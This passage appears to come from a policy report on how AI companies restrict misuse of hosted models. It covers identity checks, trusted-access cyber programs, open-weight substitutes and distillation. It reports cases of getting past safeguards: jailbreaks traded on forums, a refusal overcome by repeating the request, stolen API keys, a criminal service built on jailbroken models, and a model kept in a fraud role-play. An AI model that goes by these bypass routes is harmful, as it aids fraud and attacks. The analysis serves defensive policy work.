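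This near-absence could mean that the safeguards work, but Fable was very new. Anthropic released it on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so the public could use it for only about 65 of the 274 days. In four of the five biology cases, Anthropic had found the activity or banned the accounts by May, before Fable was available. The hacktivist with the stolen keys was also active in the spring, so none of these cases provides evidence about Fable's filters.

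Novelty is a weaker explanation for the distillers, who usually want the newest model, as MiniMax did. Yet in July, when Fable was available, DeepSeek was still targeting Opus. It may have been avoiding Fable's filters, or it may have preferred Opus for its lower price.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, since a request that gets past a filter does not produce a block for investigators to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, which makes such requests easier to find than those from the biology platform's customers, who had zero data retention. But it has exempted some organisations from data retention on Fable or Mythos.

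The absence in hacking and biology is probably mostly due to novelty, but in distillation the safeguards are probably at least part of the reason. A full year of public access to Fable would be a much better test.

### Harm that a filter cannot see

Anthropic's biology filters blocked the research it had designed them to block, such as the chikungunya and bird flu work, but they let through research that fell outside their definitions.

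One reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed studying how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The filters did not block the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a dangerous one. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One of these researchers told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports.

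Anthropic says its filters let most of the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to assess an expert's new research. The company concluded that a filter cannot reliably distinguish good intentions from bad in such work, and that only trusted users should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

Fraud can be similarly hard to filter. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps gave Claude instructions that looked like ordinary role-play. Nothing in a single conversation revealed that the customer thought the character was a real person and was paying to continue. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A filter that blocked all such requests would also block lawful companion apps, so investigators had to look at the business as a whole.

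### What an identity check adds

A person can buy many phone numbers but has only one face and one legal identity. A provider that keeps a record of the people it has banned could therefore recognise them at the next identity check. They would need somebody else's documents or cooperation to return.

Some criminals do get past identity checks. A Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's report ran software that got through them at exchanges and marketplaces, and also tricked victims into completing genuine checks and then used the approved sessions. This happened at other companies, but AI companies use similar checks. There appear to be no published figures on how many banned AI users fail an identity check or get past one.

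An identity check that fraudsters can defeat may still be worthwhile if it makes accounts more expensive. If a check raised the price of an account from $10 to $100, replacing Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts would cost about $500,000 instead of $50,000. Most scammers could not afford that, although Alibaba probably could.

The check also has to reach the right accounts. Anthropic can demand identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. An account that shows no such signs may never be checked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and cycle through free trials, so a check made only after suspicion arises may come too late.

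An approved account can still serve people whom the provider has never identified. In 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API, but an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that these verify the organisation and not each user. In an extreme case, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, and even perfect identification of the account holders would not have revealed who wrote the requests.

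### Regional blocks and a legal duty

Regional restrictions have been the least effective at keeping determined users out. Since February 2026, Anthropic has found distillation campaigns by seven companies based in China, where it does not offer its models. Most of the accounts that carried Moonshot's traffic appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. The bird flu researcher connected through servers in the United States.

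The restrictions still give Anthropic a simple reason to close an account. It banned both toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to prove that their work was dangerous. But if the researchers opened new accounts, they could do the same work until Anthropic found them again.

Most of the measures described here are Anthropic's own rules, but in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government issued the order after learning of the Amazon researchers' findings. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

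An identity check may not solve this problem, because a driving licence can confirm someone's name without confirming their nationality. Anthropic says its identity checks also help it meet legal obligations, though its help page does not list those obligations.

### Can a company keep a model secret?

The extortionist described above also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The extortionist had tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, including keys for several providers' models. Over about four days, they then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in a similar way. The stolen keys gave access to AI at the victims' expense, but only to models the victims could already use.

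Restricted release failed in another case. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier.

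The extortionist attacked from outside, while the forum group had someone with inside access. Restricted release removes the need to police millions of accounts, but makes the company depend on every employee, contractor and partner who can reach the model. If *n* organisations have access and each has a chance *p* of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

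If each organisation with access independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 40 organisations, about the number that had Mythos in April, and 96% with 650. The company can cut off a leak once it finds it, because the model stays on its own or its partners' computers, but it should expect leaks as access widens.

Anthropic widened access to Mythos quickly. It limited the April release to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an intermediate step in August, when business customers could have Mythos scan their own software. They received only a list of flaws and suggested repairs and could not query the model themselves, which should make this kind of access harder to misuse than direct access. By October, individuals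 could also apply for direct access.

### Trusted access at three companies

Google launched its own trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, in September 2026 with more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). The program gives priority to governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms. Members may not share or resell access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

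| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Lowest of three tiers only | Yes, for Daybreak Blue | No |
| Who Google or the AI company checks | Individuals by photo ID; organisations also by registration details | Individuals by government ID; organisations separately | Organisations, through background checks |
| Account security | Login with more than one factor; frequent replacement of API keys | Physical security key for individuals | Login methods that resist phishing |
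| Limits on users | 75 people in the middle tier and 25 in the top tier, by default | Approved organisations choose which users and projects have access | Internal security teams only, with records of their use |

Anthropic demands more proof from applicants whose work is more dangerous. Its lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and the company aims to decide those applications within two days. The middle tier allows attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to a test, and applicants must show evidence such as professional certificates or a record of reporting flaws. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and the US government helps to review every application.

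These schemes also address key theft, since someone who copied a trusted member's key might otherwise gain that member's extra permissions. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys, even in its lowest tier. OpenAI accepts requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses it has approved, so a copied key should not work elsewhere.

Some filters still apply to approved members. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks and extortion in all its tiers, and OpenAI warns that approved members may still have some requests blocked. These filters and the stored records offer some protection if a member is dishonest. There appear to be no published figures on how often members misuse their access.

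### What the restrictions cost honest users

Security researchers complained about Fable's filters soon after its release. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quotes one who said that "even asking for a code review" triggered the filters. Another, Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, thought it was better to start with strict filters and relax them later.

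Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change mostly helped people with everyday health or study questions. Virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules remained blocked.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the strict launch by arguing that a user whom Fable sends to Opus 5% of the time would realistically have had Opus all the time otherwise. This is a good answer for most programmers but a poor one for a virologist, whose professional questions go to Opus nearly every time.

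Anthropic has been working with the US government on a separate access scheme for life scientists. Google DeepMind gives trusted researchers its latest models to help design vaccines, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Such schemes reduce the burden of restrictions on science, but mainly for people whom a company or government already recognises. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had not published its selection criteria when it first restricted a cyber model in July 2026. OpenAI's scheme is unavailable in some regions, which excludes honest researchers there whatever proof they offer.

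Some critics object to the concentration of power. One quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that reserving such capabilities for a few slows science and is bad for humanity overall. That objection is stronger against restrictions that last for years than against a few months of restricted access that a company uses to repair software everyone depends on.

The other main drawback is the loss of privacy. An outside company, Persona, holds the identity documents and selfies that Anthropic's users submit. Anthropic says it does not use them to train models, but it may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. Members of its cyber scheme usually have to let Anthropic keep their requests, which may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control.

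Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these schemes to the checks banks run on customers, which are stricter for those who seem riskier. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. Either motive could produce a useful check, but a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have less reason to care about the people it wrongly turns away.

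Those people may have little recourse. OpenAI admitted that a technical problem in its verification process had led it to remove some individuals' access. It asked them to reapply but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber scheme reapply after seven days, and they can keep using its public models in the meantime.

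## Where do users go when a hosted model is closed to them?

Someone shut out of a hosted model can use another company's model, run an open-weight one, or work without AI. For most fraud and simple hacking, they lose little by switching. They lose more for the hardest hacking, because the best open-weight models were still clearly weaker than the best hosted ones in July 2026. But open-weight models tend to catch up within months, and illicit distillation may help them do so.

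### Switching to another company

Many misusers already use more than one company's models. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Stop News, the Russian influence operation described earlier, was apparently combining ChatGPT with other companies' tools in October 2025. If one company bans such a group, the group can make more use of the models it can still access. Researchers who counted only newly opened accounts would miss this displacement.

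Sophos, a security company, found that some sellers on criminal forums offer several models in one package. The software that offenders build around a model is also fairly easy to move to another model. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, instructions and playbooks, most of which should work with any capable model. Anthropic adds that anyone can download frameworks such as PentAGI, which supply much of the software needed to automate an attack.

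The new provider will have its own filters, but they may be weaker. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report that many forum users found DeepSeek's restrictions lighter than those of American models.

When a misuser moves to another provider, the first provider also can no longer observe them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and get past its two-factor login. Google was highly confident that they had used AI, partly because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But it did not think they had used Gemini, its own model. If so, Google could not have discovered the plan from its own account records.

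Some services that appear to have left hosted models still depend on them. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service that claimed to run an independent model, relied on commercial models that it had jailbroken (bypassed their safety rules), so the companies behind those models could still cut it off.

### Running an open-weight model

A ban from a hosted model doesn't stop someone from running an open-weight model. Google suspects that UNC6508, a spying group it links to China, installed such models inside cloud systems the group had broken into. SiliconANGLE reports that this kept the group's requests out of AI companies' monitoring of their own APIs.

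UNC6508 still depended on someone else's computers to run its model. Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that detection then depends more on the victim's own cloud security. A victim who notices unexplained computing activity can shut the model down, though UNC6508 had previously remained in some research networks for more than a year.

It is unclear whether a ban contributed to this move, since free computing power and secrecy would be reason enough. The group also seems to have been learning as it went. Gizmodo quotes Google as saying that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools".

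Offenders do not have to steal computing power, because open-weight models are cheap to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares prices for a long simulated attack that used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. That many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, and running a model on one's own machines could cost more.

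A cheap model can partly make up for a weaker one, because its user can afford to try more often. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 44 with V4-Pro. If each of those had an independent 5% chance of success on some harder task, the chance that at least one worked would be about 90%:

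1 − 0.95^44 ≈ 0.90

This helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked and the failures do not alert the victim. It does not help with a task the model can never do.

The restrictions built into these models are weak. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

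### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates put open-weight models between four and ten months behind the best hosted ones. The usual method is to take a new open-weight model, find the hosted model that performed about as well, and count the months between their releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability, on which open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a larger gap on the eight whose questions are private, possibly because developers can tune their models for public tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, has compared GLM-5.2's general and hacking abilities separately.

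| Source | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |

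AISI had found that open-weight models were 6–10 months behind hosted models in hacking for most of 2025, so they seem to have narrowed the gap. But the hosted models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever recorded.

A July test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a better idea of the distance from those newer models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Attacking it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' overall ExploitBench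 score.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models did so in six and seven. A small difference in reliability at each step could explain most of this. If every step has the same chance of success *s*, then:

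chance of completing *n* steps = *s*^*n*

Over 32 steps, a model that succeeds 93% of the time at each step would finish about one attack in ten, and one that succeeds 98.7% of the time would finish about two in three. Skilled offenders may lose less than beginners by switching to the weaker model, because an expert could take over at the step where it gets stuck and a beginner could not.

The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these results exaggerate what most banned users lose. Someone who reaches a hosted model through a fake account or a reseller still faces its filters, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A hacker who cannot get past the filters may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is weaker.

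The results also went out of date quickly. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by its predecessor, which Moonshot was offering in July.

One advantage of removing training material over using a filter is that the change stays with the model after people download it. Someone with enough data and computing power could still try to train the missing skills back in. There appears to be no published estimate of how much that would cost for K3.1 Pro.

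### Does the crime need the better model?

The average number of months that open-weight models take to catch up doesn't show whether a particular offender needs them to.

Suppose we could rate every task by difficulty, and the best hosted model could manage tasks up to 90 while the best open-weight model could manage tasks up to 75. A scam email might rate 20 and a break-in at a poorly protected small business 70, so a banned user could do either with the open-weight model. A new browser exploit might rate 85, so a banned user who wanted to write one would have to get back into the hosted model, wait for a better open-weight model, or find a human expert. The gap between the models would therefore matter only for tasks rated between 75 and 90.

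Open-weight models already make some serious attacks possible. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. In July, Kimi K3 had failed to take full control through any of 41 Chrome flaws. The tests used different browsers and methods, so they don't measure progress precisely, but they show that it is risky to assume a lagging model is harmless.

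The gap may also close suddenly for particular kinds of attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. Hosted models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

### What forum users did when jailbreaks stopped working

Hughes and colleagues give the best picture of how ordinary offenders respond to restrictions. They collected 97,895 forum discussions that mentioned AI from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 others.

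At first, forum members shared many ways to jailbreak ChatGPT and similar models. After late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some then turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody can update the model. They found these models much worse and slower, and demanding on their hardware.

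Many beginners did not need AI, because they could buy or download scripts that other people had written, and found these more useful than code from a chatbot. A ban would affect most of them very little. The people who benefited from AI coding tools could mostly program already, and often used the tools for their day jobs or lawful hobbies.

AI was more useful for schemes that make a small profit many times over, such as spam websites, mass-produced e-books and romance scams. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine tasks. A weaker model would probably be good enough for these users, though even a small increase in cost or effort matters when each sale earns little.

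This evidence is limited because open forums attract many beginners, while more successful criminals may talk privately, and because the discussions ended before the advances of 2026. Anthropic's September report describes individuals attacking many victims in ways that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they do not show that the typical forum user has become that capable. Even so, Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI had changed little should not be assumed to hold in 2026. Their account of how people react to restrictions is probably less dated.

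### Why do criminals still want hosted models?

People steal access to Claude and ChatGPT, which suggests that open-weight models are not as good for crime. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts on the main AI services, and requests for help getting round bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group has also seen attackers use specialised software to get anonymous access to premium models.

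In a 2024 forum post, a developer of a criminal chatbot said the service ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would give results as good or better.

Demand for hosted models doesn't prove that they are more capable, because some criminals may choose them for convenience. Stolen access costs almost nothing and requires no special hardware, while running a large model takes some skill. Sophos found forum members asking each other for help with basic set-up. Those who choose hosted models for convenience would switch if a seller offered an open-weight model that was equally easy to use.

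### Do restrictions only move the problem?

Zhipu's move from Fable to models with weaker safeguards, and the biology platform's move to more permissive ones, support the view that restrictions only send misuse elsewhere. The original provider can no longer see what these users are doing. If they switch to an open-weight model, there may be no provider that can see what they do. Honest users, meanwhile, still face the restrictions.

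The case for restrictions is that most offenders are less determined than Zhipu. Hughes and colleagues argue that safeguards add enough work to stop many schemes from growing, even when people can get round them. They cite the market for fake nude images, in which a forum seller in 2023 was charging $1 for one picture or $8 for ten. In early 2026, changes to Grok, xAI's model, let ordinary users of X produce sexualised images of real people without paying such a specialist or learning a jailbreak. The resulting abuse led to calls to ban the platform. Such images were already available, but a popular service made them much easier to get. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what specialists charge, since rising prices would be a sign that safeguards elsewhere were working.

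AISI makes a different argument for restrictions, which is that they give defenders time to prepare. Companies can use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose a set of systems has 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 20% of the remaining ones each month:

flaws left after *m* months = 1,000 × 0.8^*m*

In this example, 410 flaws would be left after four months, 210 after seven, and 107 after ten. If the gap narrowed from ten months to four, attackers would find almost four times as many flaws still open. The example leaves out the new flaws that developers keep adding. It also assumes that users install fixes quickly, and the Firefox exploits show how dangerous a delay could be.

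Extra time helps defenders much less against fraud. Nobody can patch a person's susceptibility to romance scams as a company patches its software, and models that can write the messages are already available to download. Restrictions on hosted models can still make fraud less convenient and give investigators a chance to catch it. But the view that misuse simply moves elsewhere is more accurate for fraud than for advanced hacking, where even a four-month delay could prevent real damage if defenders use it.

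### How distillation shortens the delay

Distillation can pass a hosted model's abilities on to people the provider has banned. A developer collects the hosted model's answers, trains its own model on them, and releases that model's files, which anyone can then use. A provider could therefore ban a hacker successfully and still lose the benefit of the ban months later because it failed to stop a developer from distilling its model.

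GLM 5.3, the model that produced the Firefox exploits, may be an example, since Zhipu had collected another company's solutions to hacking exercises before releasing it. But the model's ability to write exploits could instead have come from Zhipu's own research and other training data.

A hosted model's filters could limit how much distillers learn about hacking from it. The Decoder suggests this is why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. If Moonshot distilled Fable, as the White House claims, the filters would have let through plenty of ordinary programming but very little about attacks.

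The theory is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. If filters generally held back distilled models, these models should be further behind in hacking than in other work. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a hosted model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. Zhipu may have obtained its hacking material from a less protected model, or not through distillation at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 90.5% before Moonshot removed the attack material also suggests that Moonshot needed at most about three months to overcome whatever had held K3 back.

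Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers and compare the results. Only the developers could do that, and they have little reason to publish what they find. If distillation explains most of the catching up, stopping a few large distillers would do more to keep open-weight models behind than banning thousands of individual hackers. If it explains only a little, open-weight models would keep catching up even if every ban on distillers worked.
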